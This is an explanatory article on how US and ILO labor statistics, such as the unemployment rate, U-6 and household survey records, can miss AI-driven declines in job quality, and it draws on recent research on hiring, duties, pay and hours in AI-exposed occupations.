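# Measuring AI-driven declines in job quality that headline employment figures miss

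## What unemployment figures count and what makes a job worse

Artificial intelligence can harm workers without putting them out of work. An employer who automates part of a job may cut its hours, hand its skilled tasks to software, or send the remaining work to outside contractors in small pieces. A graduate who finds no opening in one field may settle for a job in another. These people still have paid work, so they don't add to the unemployment rate, but they lose job quality. Job quality means how good a job is for the person in it, judged by pay, hours, security, use of skills, control over the work and the demands of the work. A decline can involve underemployment, skill downgrading, task fragmentation or income volatility, and measuring each requires a different kind of record.

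In November 2026 the US unemployment rate fell to 4 percent even though employers cut 6,000 jobs, according to the Associated Press' *November jobs report* (2026). That rate does not measure anything about the jobs held by the other 96 percent of the labor force.

### Employed, unemployed or outside the labor force

The US unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly household survey. Interviewers ask what each person aged 16 or over did during a "reference week", usually the week that includes the 12th of the month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Concepts and Definitions (CPS)* gives the criteria for sorting people into three groups based on the answers.

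People count as employed if they worked at least one hour in the survey week for pay or in their own business, even one that lost money. Unpaid work in a family business counts if it totals at least 15 hours. People away from a job because of illness, vacation or bad weather are also employed. People who were not employed by this definition count as unemployed if they were available for work and had made at least one active attempt to find a job in the previous four weeks, such as sending an application. Browsing job advertisements does not qualify. People on temporary layoff who expect a recall need not have searched. Everyone else is outside the labor force, including those who want a job but have stopped looking. The unemployment rate is the unemployed as a share of the labor force, which is the employed plus the unemployed.

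The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives employment precedence over job search, so a person who works for one hour on Tuesday and spends the rest of the week applying for jobs is employed. That person adds as much to the employment count as a surgeon who worked 60 hours.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, uses the same one-hour rule and the same priority for employment. Its standard, the International Conference of Labour Statisticians' *Resolution concerning statistics of work, employment and labour underutilization* (2013), sets a low threshold so that the count includes part-time, temporary, casual and sporadic work, and with it all the labor that goes into production. That is sensible for measuring national output, but it makes "employed" a very wide category and means that only people with no work at all can count as unemployed.

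### Wider measures of labor underuse

The Bureau also publishes six rates, U-1 to U-6, that run from narrow to broad. U-1 covers only people unemployed for 15 weeks or more, and U-2 only those who lost a job or finished a temporary one. U-3 is the official unemployment rate. U-4 adds discouraged workers, who want a job but have stopped looking because they think they have no chance of one. U-5 adds everyone "marginally attached" to the labor force, meaning people who want a job, could start one, and have searched in the past 12 months but not in the past four weeks. U-6 then adds people who work part time for economic reasons:

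U-6 = (unemployed + marginally attached + part time for economic reasons) ÷ (labor force + marginally attached) × 100

The part-time workers are added only to the numerator because the labor force, which is the denominator, already includes them. To qualify, a person must have worked between 1 and 34 hours in the reference week and give an economic reason for working part time, such as slack work or being unable to find a full-time job. Those who usually work part time must also want full-time work and be available for it.

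The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) reports 7.07 million people unemployed in October 2026, 1.64 million marginally attached, 4.84 million working part time for economic reasons, and a labor force of 170.68 million. U-6 calculated from these figures is about 7.9 percent, up from 7.6 percent in September by the same calculation, while the unemployment rate fell from 4.2 percent to 4.1 percent. U-6 rose mostly because 339,000 more people were working part time for economic reasons. Nearly all of that increase came from slack work, and the number who could find only part-time jobs hardly changed.

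The number of part-time workers who want full-time jobs fell 8 percent in November, more than reversing the October rise, according to Marketplace's *The number of part-time workers who want full-time jobs fell in November* (2026). One month of U-6 data is weak evidence because the CPS samples about 60,000 households. Even total employment has to change by about 650,000 in a month before the Bureau of Labor Statistics treats the change as statistically significant.

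The ILO standard has four headline rates of its own:

- LU1 is the unemployment rate.
- LU2 adds people in time-related underemployment, who work fewer hours than a set threshold, want more hours and are available to work them.
- LU3 adds the "potential labor force" to the unemployed instead. These are people who searched for work but could not start yet, and people who want work and could start but did not search.
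- LU4 combines all three groups.

LU4 is the closest measure to U-6 but somewhat broader, because the potential labor force can include people who haven't searched for work in the past year. Each country also sets its own hours threshold. None of the four rates accounts for skills. The International Conference of Labour Statisticians recommended indicators of skill-related and income-related "inadequate employment" only as supplements, so a chemist who drives a delivery van for 40 hours a week does not count as underused in any headline figure.

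### What job quality covers

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, uses a framework that divides job quality into three dimensions. *Measuring and Assessing Job Quality* (Cazes, Hijzen and Saint-Martin, 2015) sets out the framework in detail, and the G20's labor ministers endorsed it the same year. Earnings quality combines the level of pay with how evenly it is spread across the workforce. Labor market security depends on the risk of becoming unemployed, how long unemployment is likely to last, and how much public insurance softens the loss. The quality of the working environment depends on how a job's demands (workload, time pressure, physical effort) compare with its resources (autonomy, chances to learn, support from colleagues and managers). High demands count as "job strain" only when the worker lacks the resources to meet them.

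Cazes and colleagues preferred job features that an outsider could observe, and they left out job satisfaction because it varies with people's preferences and attitudes. They also did not combine the three dimensions into one index, because workers differ in how much pay they would give up for a better working environment and there is no obvious way to choose weights that suit everyone.

AI may well improve some dimensions of job quality while worsening others. In manufacturing and finance, four in five workers who use AI say it improved their performance and three in five say it made work more enjoyable, according to the OECD's *Job quality*; yet 60 percent of workers overall worry about losing their jobs to it. These answers come from different groups, and worry is not the same as measured risk, but averaging the two would hide both the reported benefits and the worry.

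The framework's security dimension is based on unemployment, so it misses the insecurity of people who stay in work but whose income swings from month to month.

### The four symptoms and what they resemble

One kind of underemployment, called time-related, is working fewer hours than one wants and is available to work. It appears in US statistics as part-time work for economic reasons. In October 2026, 22.7 million Americans worked part time for noneconomic reasons such as childcare, study, poor health or partial retirement, nearly five times the number who did so for economic reasons. A rising share of part-time jobs is therefore not a sign of harm until one knows why people hold them. The classification also depends on what people tell the interviewer. A parent whose employer has cut their hours, but who could not take a full-time job for lack of childcare, may be counted as working part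 time for noneconomic reasons.

Skill-related underemployment means holding a job that requires less education or skill than the worker has. Some of it is ordinary early-career mismatch, as when a history graduate waits tables for a year before finding an office job. It becomes worrying when it persists, or when it affects more people than it did in earlier graduating classes at the same stage. Researchers use different methods to decide which jobs need a degree, so their totals differ.

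Skill downgrading is the process by which work comes to use less skill, whereas skill-related underemployment is a state. Downgrading happens when a worker takes a lower-skilled job or when a job loses its skilled tasks. A move between jobs can be detected because the worker's occupation changes, but downgrading within a job may leave no trace. For example, a translator who now corrects machine output can have the same title, employer and salary as before. A job that loses only its routine tasks to software and keeps the difficult ones has not been downgraded, because it uses more skill, though it may also become more tiring.

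Task fragmentation is the splitting of a job into smaller pieces of work that are assigned or paid for separately. Like specialization, it narrows what a person does, but a specialist such as a tax lawyer still has a whole job and usually a deeper skill, while someone paid per invoice checked does separate pieces of work with unpaid waiting and searching in between. Official job counts are poorly suited to measuring this. Under the ILO standard, a self-employed person has one job for each business they own, however many clients they serve, so two hundred small tasks for fifty clients count as one job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics did ask about short tasks that workers find and are paid for through mobile apps, in four questions added to a supplementary survey in May 2017.

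Income volatility is how much a person's income varies from one period, usually a month, to the next. It is easy to confuse with low pay. A worker who earns $2,000 every month has a low income with no volatility. Another who earns $1,000 and $3,000 in alternate months has the same annual total and may be unable to pay the rent in half of them. (Several formulas exist for putting a number on this.)

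### One graduate in the official figures

In an invented example, a computer science graduate works 22 hours a week in a shop at $18 an hour and, when tasks are available, does them online as a self-employed contractor at $20 an hour. A few years earlier, the graduate would have started in a full-time software job at $1,600 a week. The graduate wants full-time work, could start at once, and applies for jobs every week. There are 45 hours of online tasks in March, none in April and 15 in May, all in the survey week. The shop has four paydays each month, and the hours threshold for the ILO measure is 35.

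| | March | April | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop hours in the survey week | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Online task hours in the survey week | 6 | 0 | 15 |
| Total hours in the survey week | 28 | 22 | 37 |
| Income for the whole month | $2,484 | $1,584 | $1,884 |
| Status in the unemployment rate | Employed | Employed | Employed |
| In the top line of U-6 | Yes | Yes | No |
| ILO time-related underemployment, by usual hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
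| Multiple jobholder | Yes | No | Yes |

The unemployment rate counts the graduate as employed in all three months, despite the job applications. U-6 includes the graduate until May, when a busy week of tasks brings total hours to 37. Because the CPS adds up hours across all jobs and the limit is 34, the graduate drops out of the measure in a month when income was $600 lower than in March. A statistical office that applied the ILO definition to usual hours would still include the graduate. If the shop raised the schedule to 35 hours a week, both measures would exclude the graduate for good, despite the degree.

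For occupation and earnings, unlike hours, the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses only the main job, the one with the most usual hours. The graduate is therefore recorded as a retail worker with usual weekly earnings of $396, and the earnings data omit the income from online tasks and its fluctuations. The CPS does record the degree, so an analyst can compare it with the occupation to identify skill-related underemployment, but none of the six official rates is based on that comparison.

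The monthly survey of employers, the source of the headline figure for jobs gained or lost, shows even less. It counts the shop job as one job and leaves out unincorporated self-employed work. A software job would also have added one to the total. Because the graduate never held the software job, their history contains no layoff or pay cut, and the loss is visible only by comparison with earlier graduates.

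These records also contain no information about AI. Researchers usually add it by assigning each occupation an AI exposure score, which estimates the share of the occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. The score does not show that anyone in the occupation is using AI.

Economists at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) compared unemployment across such groups in *What is really happening to jobs?*. Since 2022 the rate had risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. That is decent evidence against large job losses from AI so far, though the economists acknowledge that there may be pockets of disruption that aggregate data do not reveal. The comparison could not have detected what happened to the graduate, because the data classify employed people by their current occupation. The graduate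 is counted as a retail worker, with a retail worker's exposure score. If the graduate had found no work at all, there would have been no previous occupation to score.

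## Why jobs could get worse before unemployment rises

An employer that needs less labor because of AI can hire fewer people, shorten hours, hold down pay rises, change what its staff do, or move some work to contractors. Some of these changes cost almost nothing and can start within weeks, whereas an employer that lays people off pays severance, loses their know-how, and may regret the decision if the software works less well than expected. Unemployment rises only when people lose jobs faster or take longer to find new ones, and the cheaper changes need not cause either.

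### Ways to use less labor without layoffs

Not hiring is usually the cheapest way for an employer to reduce staff. Leaving a vacancy unfilled involves no notice period or dispute, and the employer can advertise the job again the next month. A firm that loses 2 percent of its staff a month to quits and retirements, and replaces none of them, is about a fifth smaller after a year. This mostly hurts people outside the firm, such as new graduates, who will probably never know that the jobs would have existed.

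Hours can change quickly where a manager sets the schedule each week and pays by the hour, as in many shops and call centers. Cutting a salaried analyst's workload saves no money unless the salary falls too. Pay growth takes longer to adjust because most employers review pay once a year. They rarely cut pay, since cuts hurt morale and the best people may leave first. But with inflation at 3 percent, a pay freeze lowers real pay by about 3 percent in a year.

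Employers face few formal barriers to changing workers' duties. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, model a labor market in which the employer decides how workers divide their time among tasks, and workers cannot enforce a promise of better ones. In practice, unions and job descriptions set some limits, but few office workers have a contract that guarantees them the skilled part of their work. The harder part is retraining people and rearranging work around the software, which can take months. Many firms seem willing to do this. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, cite a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey in which firms were more likely to retrain workers in AI-exposed occupations than to lay them off.

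Employers can drop contractors easily, but setting them up takes effort because someone has to separate out a piece of the work, explain it and check the result. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) treats such hand-offs as a cost that discourages employers from splitting jobs, whether the pieces would go to colleagues or to outsiders. In this theory, a job's wage bill is the total skill its tasks demand multiplied by the total time they take, so an employer who combines tasks into one job pays for skill that goes unused during the easier tasks. Splitting the job avoids that waste but adds hand-off time, which is paid at the rate of the worker who hands the task over.

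AI could fragment jobs or consolidate them, depending on how much skill and time the remaining human work needs. Suppose a job's cost is the total skill its tasks need multiplied by their total hours. Drafting a report needs 3 units of skill for 2 hours, and formatting it needs 1 unit for 2 hours. One job covering both costs (3 + 1) × (2 + 2) = 16. Two jobs cost 6 + 2 = 8, plus 9 if the hand-off takes the drafter 3 hours, so one job is cheaper. If AI writes the draft and leaves a 2-hour check that needs 1 unit of skill, one job costs 8 and two cost 7, including 3 for the hand-off, so splitting is cheaper. If the check takes only half an hour, one job costs 5 and two cost 5.5, so one job is cheaper again.

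### How unemployment can stay level while hires get worse

Economists often describe unemployment as a balance between two flows. Let *s* be the share of employed people who lose their jobs in a month, *f* the share of unemployed people who find one, and *u* the unemployment rate. Each month *s*(1 − *u*) of the labor force becomes unemployed and *fu* leaves unemployment. The rate is steady when these flows are equal, which gives:

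u = s ÷ (s + f)

With *s* = 0.015 and *f* = 0.30, unemployment is 0.015 ÷ 0.315, or 4.8 percent.

The formula does not include the quality of the jobs people find. Suppose that 20 percent of the unemployed find a good job each month and 10 percent find a poor one. If AI reduces openings for good jobs and job seekers take poor ones instead, those figures might become 12 percent and 18 percent. They still add up to 30 percent, so unemployment stays at 4.8 percent, but the share of hires into good jobs falls from 67 percent to 40 percent. In a labor force of 10,000, about 143 people find work each month in both cases, but the number who find a good job drops from 95 to 57.

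A survey of all workers would show this change slowly, even if it distinguished good jobs from poor ones. If 1.5 percent of workers lose their jobs each month and nobody moves directly from one job to another, the share of all workers in good jobs falls from 67 percent to about 62 percent in the first year. It takes nearly four years to fall halfway from 67 to 40 percent. Data on new hires would show the change immediately.

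A hiring slowdown can also leave unemployment unchanged, because the unemployment rate depends only on the ratio of *s* to *f*. If the rates of job finding and job loss both fall by a sixth, *f* becomes 0.25, *s* becomes 0.0125, and unemployment is still 4.8 percent. People with jobs are less likely to lose them but have fewer chances to move to better ones.

### Expert and inexpert tasks

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that the effect of automation on pay and employment depends on which tasks it removes from a job as well as how many. They assume that workers can do any task at or below their level of expertise but none above it, and that everyone in an occupation must be able to do all the tasks left to humans. Only people with enough expertise for the hardest remaining task can therefore enter the occupation.

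An insurance claims handler might have four tasks: entering claim details, phoning customers, collecting documents and deciding who was at fault. If software takes over deciding fault, anyone who can phone customers and handle documents can do the job. More people can apply, so employment rises and pay stagnates or falls. If software takes over data entry instead, the job still needs someone who can decide fault, and that person has more time for it. Pay rises, while employment stays flat or falls. The handler loses a quarter of the tasks in both cases, and course slides from MIT (2026) describe the same two outcomes for any occupation that loses that share.

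Computers have already done this to two kinds of clerk. They took over routine bookkeeping from accounting clerks, who kept the problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost more expert work, such as computing prices and checking stock against specifications, and kept the counting, stocking and weighing. Autor and Thompson give these US figures, with pay adjusted for inflation:

| | Employed in 1980 | Employed in 2018 | Hourly pay in 1980 | Hourly pay in 2018 |
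|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Inventory clerks' pay fell by 13 percent while their number nearly tripled, so the occupation added to total employment as its pay got worse. Thompson told MIT Sloan that satellite navigation lowered taxi drivers' wages and greatly increased their number by automating their knowledge of local streets.

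Autor and Thompson tested the argument on 303 occupations, scoring expertise by how rare and specialized the words in official task descriptions are. They compared a 1977 government directory with the 2018 edition of O\*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations. For a given number of tasks, a rise in expertise of a tenth of a standard deviation was associated with about 1.8 percent higher pay and 5 percent lower employment. The relationship fits the theory but poorly predicts what will happen to any single job, since expertise change alone accounts for less than 4 percent of the variation in pay growth between occupations.

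The employment prediction also requires demand for an occupation's output to grow strongly as the output gets cheaper. Autor and Thompson accept that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen simply because employers needed no more bookkeeping. Their data also cannot clearly separate a fall in existing workers' pay from the arrival of lower-paid newcomers. If newcomers explain most of the fall in average pay, they may be earning more than before, and the older workers may have lost little.

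### Uneven effects inside one occupation

Pay can diverge among people with the same job title. In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2026) model workers whose skills differ across tasks. In their model, when AI takes over one task, the remaining tasks become more important, which helps workers who are good at them and hurts those who were best at the automated task. In office and administrative work, they project that specialists in processing information will leave and lose pay, while workers who are better at dealing with customers or coordinating will stay and earn more.

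Two hypothetical clerks are paid the value of what they produce. One produces $30 an hour processing information and $18 serving customers, and the other does the reverse. Both split their day evenly between the two tasks, so each earns $24 an hour. After AI takes over information processing, both serve customers full time, and the first clerk's pay falls to $18 while the second's rises to $30. Average pay in the occupation is still $24. If the first clerk then leaves for a $20 job in another occupation, the average rises to $30, even though that clerk earns $4 an hour less than before AI took over the task.

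Across the whole workforce, Freund and Mann project average pay gains for workers with moderate exposure to AI and losses for those with high exposure, with wide differences within occupations. They estimate how pay would change if AI automated particular tasks, so their results are not evidence that this has happened.

### Displacement down the job ladder

A clerk who takes a lower-paid job elsewhere competes with the people who already do that work. Beaudry, Green and Sand (2016), in *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks*, argue that this happened on a large scale after about 2000, when the technology boom ended and demand for cognitive tasks began to fall. Highly skilled workers took less skilled jobs and increasingly displaced less educated workers from them. The effects were present before the 2008 financial crisis and became more obvious after it.

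When graduate jobs disappear, competition for lower-level jobs increases, because graduates can usually do a shop job but most shop workers can't do a graduate one. Suppose there are 100 graduate jobs, 100 mid-level jobs and 100 basic jobs, all filled. If ten graduate jobs disappear, ten graduates take mid-level jobs, and the ten people they displace look for basic ones. If employers create ten more basic jobs, twenty people have moved down and nobody is unemployed. If they don't, ten people end up without work. They would probably be the least educated, whose occupations may have little exposure to AI, so a comparison like SIEPR's would count the harm in the wrong group.

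The episode is a useful precedent for AI. However, graduates were moving into lower-level jobs two decades before chatbots came into wide use, so a rise in the number doing so now is not by itself evidence that AI is the cause.

### The case that AI improves jobs

Workers can benefit from losing tasks. Computers took over much of the drudgery in accounting clerks' jobs, and clerks employed in 2018 earned 39 percent more in real terms than those employed in 1980.

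In Althoff and Reichardt's model, AI can speed up tasks, take them over or simplify them. Simplified tasks need less skill, so people who could not do them before now can. The researchers used a long-running US survey of people's careers to estimate how skills affect pay, had language models rate what AI could do to each task, and simulated slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the moderate scenario, average wages rise by 28 percent and the ratio of pay at the 90th percentile to pay at the 10th falls by 24 percent. RFBerlin's *Will AI Make Workers Better Off?* reaches a similar result with a different model. It finds that real wages rise broadly, total real income rises by 8.7 percent, and lower-income groups benefit more, even though many cognitive occupations shrink.

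The 28 percent gain depends heavily on everyone using AI. Less skilled workers have been slower to adopt it, and once Althoff and Reichardt include the cost of adoption, average wages rise by only 0.3 percent, though the pay ratio still falls by 15 percent. They also assume perfect competition between employers, so pay always equals the value a worker adds. An employer with few local rivals could pay less than that. In the model, people build skills by doing tasks that stretch them, so simpler tasks leave them less skilled on average.

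del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, have a broader objection to the theoretical literature. Most models compare the economy before and after a new technology, and so pass over the spells of unemployment, mismatched skills and rigid wages in between. Althoff and Reichardt do simulate the transition. They still find gains for current workers, equivalent to a 15 to 45 percent rise in lifetime wages in the moderate scenario, but that is before they add the adoption costs.

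A task that AI has simplified can be an improvement for one worker and a move to less skilled work for another. A paralegal who can now draft contracts has a better job, while the junior lawyer who used to draft them may have a worse one. In Althoff and Reichardt's simulations, the occupations that gain the most employment are often those whose relative wages fall the most. Falling pay or skill requirements in an occupation are therefore weak evidence of harm unless we also know what its workers did before.

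### When unemployment would move first

Sudden layoffs would raise unemployment before jobs got worse. If the monthly rate of job loss doubled to 0.03 and job finding stayed at 0.30, unemployment would reach 7.8 percent within three months and keep rising toward 9.1 percent. That could happen if many firms replaced whole departments at once, or if a recession prompted cuts that employers had been putting off.

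Unemployment would also rise early if job seekers turned down poor jobs. Graduates who can live with their parents, for example, might accept only good jobs. If their chance of finding one falls from 20 percent a month to 12 percent, as in the earlier example, their unemployment rate rises from 7.0 percent to 11.1 percent, while every job they take is still good. This holds only for graduates who keep applying for jobs, not for those who wait out the slump in a master's program.

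Slower hiring also raises unemployment if job loss does not fall with it. Ahn and Carollo found some evidence that this is already happening. Since large language models arrived, job finding has declined more for workers with high AI exposure and adoption than for others, while the difference in job loss between the groups has changed little. Unemployment has also risen more for the first group. This differs from SIEPR's result, perhaps because Ahn and Carollo measured adoption, using the AI skills that employers ask for in job postings, as well as exposure.

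Ahn and Carollo use the underlying trends in job loss and job finding in the two-flow model to estimate the natural rate of unemployment, which is the rate without the ups and downs of the business cycle. They estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that it has risen by about 0.2 percentage points since AI models arrived.

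## Monthly household surveys of hours, pay and duties

The Current Population Survey is the fastest source on working conditions that covers the whole US workforce. Besides the unemployment rate, it provides data on hours, pay and duties, and researchers can download the individual records within weeks of the interviews. Those records show fewer openings and more changes of duties in the occupations most exposed to AI, but no general shift to part-time work.

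### How the survey works

The Census Bureau draws a sample of addresses, and one adult usually answers for everyone in the household. Interviewers contact each address every month for four months, skip the next eight, and return for another four. A household that joins in January 2025 answers from January to April that year and again from January to April 2026. Because most addresses stay in the sample from one month to the next, researchers can link a person's records across months and see who found a job, lost one or changed employer.

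Monthly household surveys lose track of anyone who moves house, because interviewers return to the same address and talk to whoever lives there now. A graduate who gives up on finding work in a city and moves in with parents disappears from the linked records just when their situation changes.

Interviewers ask people for their usual weekly hours and the hours they worked in the reference week. They ask people working fewer than 35 hours why, which is needed to calculate U-6, but don't ask people who usually work 35 hours or more whether they want extra hours.

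CPS interviewers ask about earnings only in the fourth and eighth interviews, which are a year apart, and they ask what employees usually earn in their main job. These two readings of usual pay per person cannot be used to measure how much income varies from month to month.

Interviewers also ask people who have the same employer as a month earlier whether their usual activities and duties have changed. The question's main purpose is to let the Census Bureau keep a person's existing occupation code if nothing has changed. It is the survey's only monthly question about changes within a job, though it was not designed to measure technological change.

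### Part-time workers who want full-time jobs

The number of people working part time for economic reasons fell by 414,000 in August 2026, to 4.4 million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It was about 4.5 million in September and 4.84 million in October. Marketplace reported an 8 percent fall for November, which implies about 4.45 million. The number rose or fell by more than 300,000 in three of these four months, probably more because of sampling noise than because of employers' plans.

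U-6 likely also fell in November. *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (Berger, 2026) puts the unemployment rate at 4.03 percent before rounding, and *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the labor force shrank by about 178,000. If the number of marginally attached people stayed at its October level, U-6 was about 7.5 percent, down from 7.9 percent.

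Even U-6 omits many people who want work. In August, 5.7 million people outside the labor force wanted a job, but only 1.7 million of them counted as marginally attached. The other 4 million had not searched in the past year or could not start work.

The Bureau does not publish U-6 by AI exposure, but researchers can compare groups of workers by their exposure scores.

### Weaker hiring in exposed occupations

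Ahn and Carollo used Current Population Survey records from 2012 to May 2026. Their exposure score is based on the share of an occupation's tasks that could be done in half the time or less, without loss of quality, using a language model or software built on one. They sorted occupations into four bands, from below 25 percent of tasks to 75 percent and above. The top band includes software developers, bookkeeping clerks and data entry keyers, and makes up 4 percent of the labor force.

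They measure adoption by industry rather than occupation, using the AI skills listed in job postings, because the people who install AI often have different occupations from the people it affects. For example, a company might hire software engineers to build a chatbot that replaces customer service staff.

Between the end of 2022 and May 2026, unemployment rose by 1.4 percentage points in the top exposure band, 0.6 points in the next and 0.4 points in the lower two. Slower hiring accounts for most of the difference. Moves between employers also declined most among highly exposed workers, so those whose jobs are getting worse have fewer chances to leave. Job finding and job switching recovered somewhat in the first half of 2026 among workers with both high exposure and high adoption.

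Workers with high AI exposure and high adoption started with low unemployment. Their rate averaged 3.4 percent from 2012 to 2026, compared with 6.7 percent for workers with low exposure and low adoption.

The size of the gap also depends on how researchers treat people who have never had a job and so have no exposure score. When Ahn and Carollo gave them scores based on similar people with little work history, the increase in the lowest band grew from 0.4 to 0.9 points. People without scores account for 0.2 points of the 0.7-point rise in overall unemployment, and researchers can only guess at their exposure.

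### Duties, pay and hours of those still employed

In an average month, about 1.1 percent of workers in each band of AI exposure report that their duties have changed. The rate moved similarly across bands through 2024, but from about 2025 it rose noticeably faster in the most exposed band. Ahn and Carollo conclude that firms are reorganizing work within existing jobs while hiring fewer people from outside.

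This result is based on few people. Ahn and Carollo's analysis of job loss since 2023 uses about 30,000 employed people a month. The top band is 4 percent of that, or 1,200 people. If 1.1 percent of them report changed duties, the band's monthly figure comes from about 13 people. Ahn and Carollo average over 12 months, which helps, but another year of data would make the rise more convincing.

A change of duties may be good for the worker. Suppose one insurance clerk moves from typing in claims to settling disputes with customers, while another moves from settling disputes to checking the software's decisions. Both would answer yes when asked whether their duties had changed, although the first has moved to more skilled work and the second probably to less skilled work. Workers may also answer yes because of a promotion or a new manager. A yes does not establish task fragmentation either,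 since the survey does not ask whether an employer has split the job into pieces or pays for them separately. One follow-up question, on whether the new duties need more or less skill, would make the answers much more useful.

Gradual downgrading could go unreported. A translator who corrects slightly more machine output each month may never feel that the job has changed since the last interview.

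Ahn and Carollo compared each person's hourly pay in the fourth and eighth interviews, adjusting for age, sex, education, industry and the number of vacancies per job seeker in the occupation. Before 2023, hourly pay grew 0.79 percentage points a year faster for each standard deviation of AI exposure. From 2023, that advantage was 0.37 points. The advantage from working in a high-adoption industry shrank from 1.82 points to 0.25. Exposed workers' pay was still growing faster than other people's, so the smaller advantage does not indicate a pay cut. Highly exposed workers who changed employers still got larger raises, though the estimates for job changers are imprecise.

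The results for hours are more mixed. Each standard deviation of exposure was associated with 39 extra minutes of work a week before 2023 and 31 afterward. In industries with high adoption, people worked 18 minutes less per standard deviation before 2023, but only 8 minutes less afterward. These changes don't show whether people wanted the hours they gained or lost.

### What the 0.2-point estimate contains

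Ahn and Carollo estimate that the natural rate of unemployment has risen by about 0.2 percentage points, which would be some 340,000 people in today's labor force. They applied the two-flow model separately to four groups of workers, leaving out the pandemic months from March 2020 to December 2021, and then added the groups together.

A simplified calculation using average rates for the group with high exposure and high adoption shows how slower hiring raises unemployment. In a typical month, 0.7 percent of the group's workers become unemployed and 22.9 percent of its unemployed find work, which implies an unemployment rate of 3.0 percent. If the share finding work falls by 3 percentage points, the group's unemployment rate rises to 3.4 percent. The group is 24 percent of the labor force, so the national rate rises by about 0.1 percentage points.

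In the full estimate, workers with high exposure and high adoption contribute 0.12 points and those with high exposure but low adoption add 0.05, so the part connected with high exposure is about 0.17 points. Workers with low exposure and low adoption add another 0.05, for which Ahn and Carollo suggest causes such as immigration. A different method, based on how much workers' chances of finding a job have diverged, gives 0.09 to 0.14 points. Given the uncertainty, Ahn and Carollo treat the result as a sign of upward risk.

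### Fewer young workers, but not more part-time work

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) covers how jobs changed as AI advanced from chatbots to reasoning models and then to agents, which can carry out multi-step tasks. They had three language models rate about 99,000 small pieces of work at each stage, and used the ratings to calculate how much each occupation's exposure to AI had grown. That growth correlates fairly well with workers' own reports of using AI (0.71 across occupations).

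They then compared changes between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026 in occupations whose exposure grew a lot with changes in occupations that had similar workers but whose exposure grew less. The table gives the difference associated with one standard deviation of growth in exposure, roughly the gap between an average office support occupation and an average computer occupation. An asterisk marks results statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

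| | Number of workers | Unemployment rate | Share usually working part time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All workers | −2% | +0.16 points | −0.74 points* |
| Under 30 | −8%* | −0.04 points | +0.13 points |
| Aged 30 to 49 | +1% | +0.31 points* | −1.05 points* |
| No bachelor's degree | −5%* | −0.01 points | −0.22 points |
| Bachelor's degree or more | +3% | +0.55 points* | −1.09 points* |

The fall in part-time work is evidence that employers have not been responding to AI mainly by cutting hours. The measure includes everyone who usually works part time, whatever the reason, so it does not directly measure time-related underemployment. But a large move to short hours in exposed occupations should still have increased part-time work.

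Average hours in these occupations rose by 12 minutes a week and average hourly pay by about 2 percent, but neither result means that a typical worker's job improved. If eight people work 40 hours and two work 20, the average is 36. If the two part-timers leave without being replaced, the average rises to 40, although the other eight still work the same hours. Most of the rise in hours came from a drop in the number of part-time workers. The gain in pay disappeared when Dominski and colleagues compared workers with the same characteristics.

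The number of workers under 30 fell most among those without a degree, by about 10 percent. Office and administrative occupations account for 42 percent of the overall decline among under-30s, and customer service representatives alone account for about a quarter. Computer and mathematical occupations, where exposure grew most, account for only 2 percent, which is surprising given how much of the public worry concerns young programmers.

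The young people who were never hired do not raise unemployment in these occupations, because the CPS classifies unemployed people by their last job. Linked interviews give some evidence that hiring fell. Among under-30s without a degree, monthly entries into exposed occupations fell by 1.45 for every 100 already there, while those in the jobs were no more likely to leave. Some of those not hired may be studying or out of work, and others may have taken worse jobs in less exposed occupations.

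The 8 percent decline depends on data from two quarters of 2026, and three-year comparisons ending in 2025 give 3 to 5 percent. Dominski and colleagues found no such decline before generative AI. Adjusting for remote work reduces the 8 percent estimate to between 4 and 8 percent, depending on the measure. They do not claim to have proved that AI caused the decline. Atkinson and Yamco (*Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, 2026) likewise found a link between exposure and falling employment only for younger workers.

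### Graduates in the summer of 2026

Many people expected unemployment to rise first among new graduates. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the CPS to follow people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who were no longer studying. They focused on June, July and August, when new graduates start looking for work and the group's unemployment rate is nearly 2 percentage points higher than in the rest of the year.

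The rate for young graduates did not jump in the summer of 2026 compared with the previous four summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu then added the "sidelined unemployed", people who say they want a job but are not actively searching. This raised the graduate rate by nearly 2 points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

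This is useful evidence against a sudden collapse in graduates' chances of finding any job, but it does not show whether the jobs they found were good. The New York Fed's underemployment rate, which covers graduates in jobs that do not need a degree, has risen only slightly in three years, according to EPI's *Class of 2026*.

SIEPR's figure for unemployment among new graduates is worse, at 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 points from three years earlier. The starting year affects the size of that increase, since early 2023 came just after the post-pandemic hiring boom. Small samples also make such rates harder to compare.

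### Changes too small or too concentrated to show

For a rate of 6 percent measured on 1,000 randomly chosen people, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is:

1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 1,000) = 0.015

The true rate could be anywhere from 4.5 to 7.5 percent. A comparison between two years has a margin of error of about 2.1 points because both figures are uncertain. A rise of 1.6 points between two samples of that size might therefore be due to chance. Researchers can pool several months of data to get a larger sample, but then they detect changes later.

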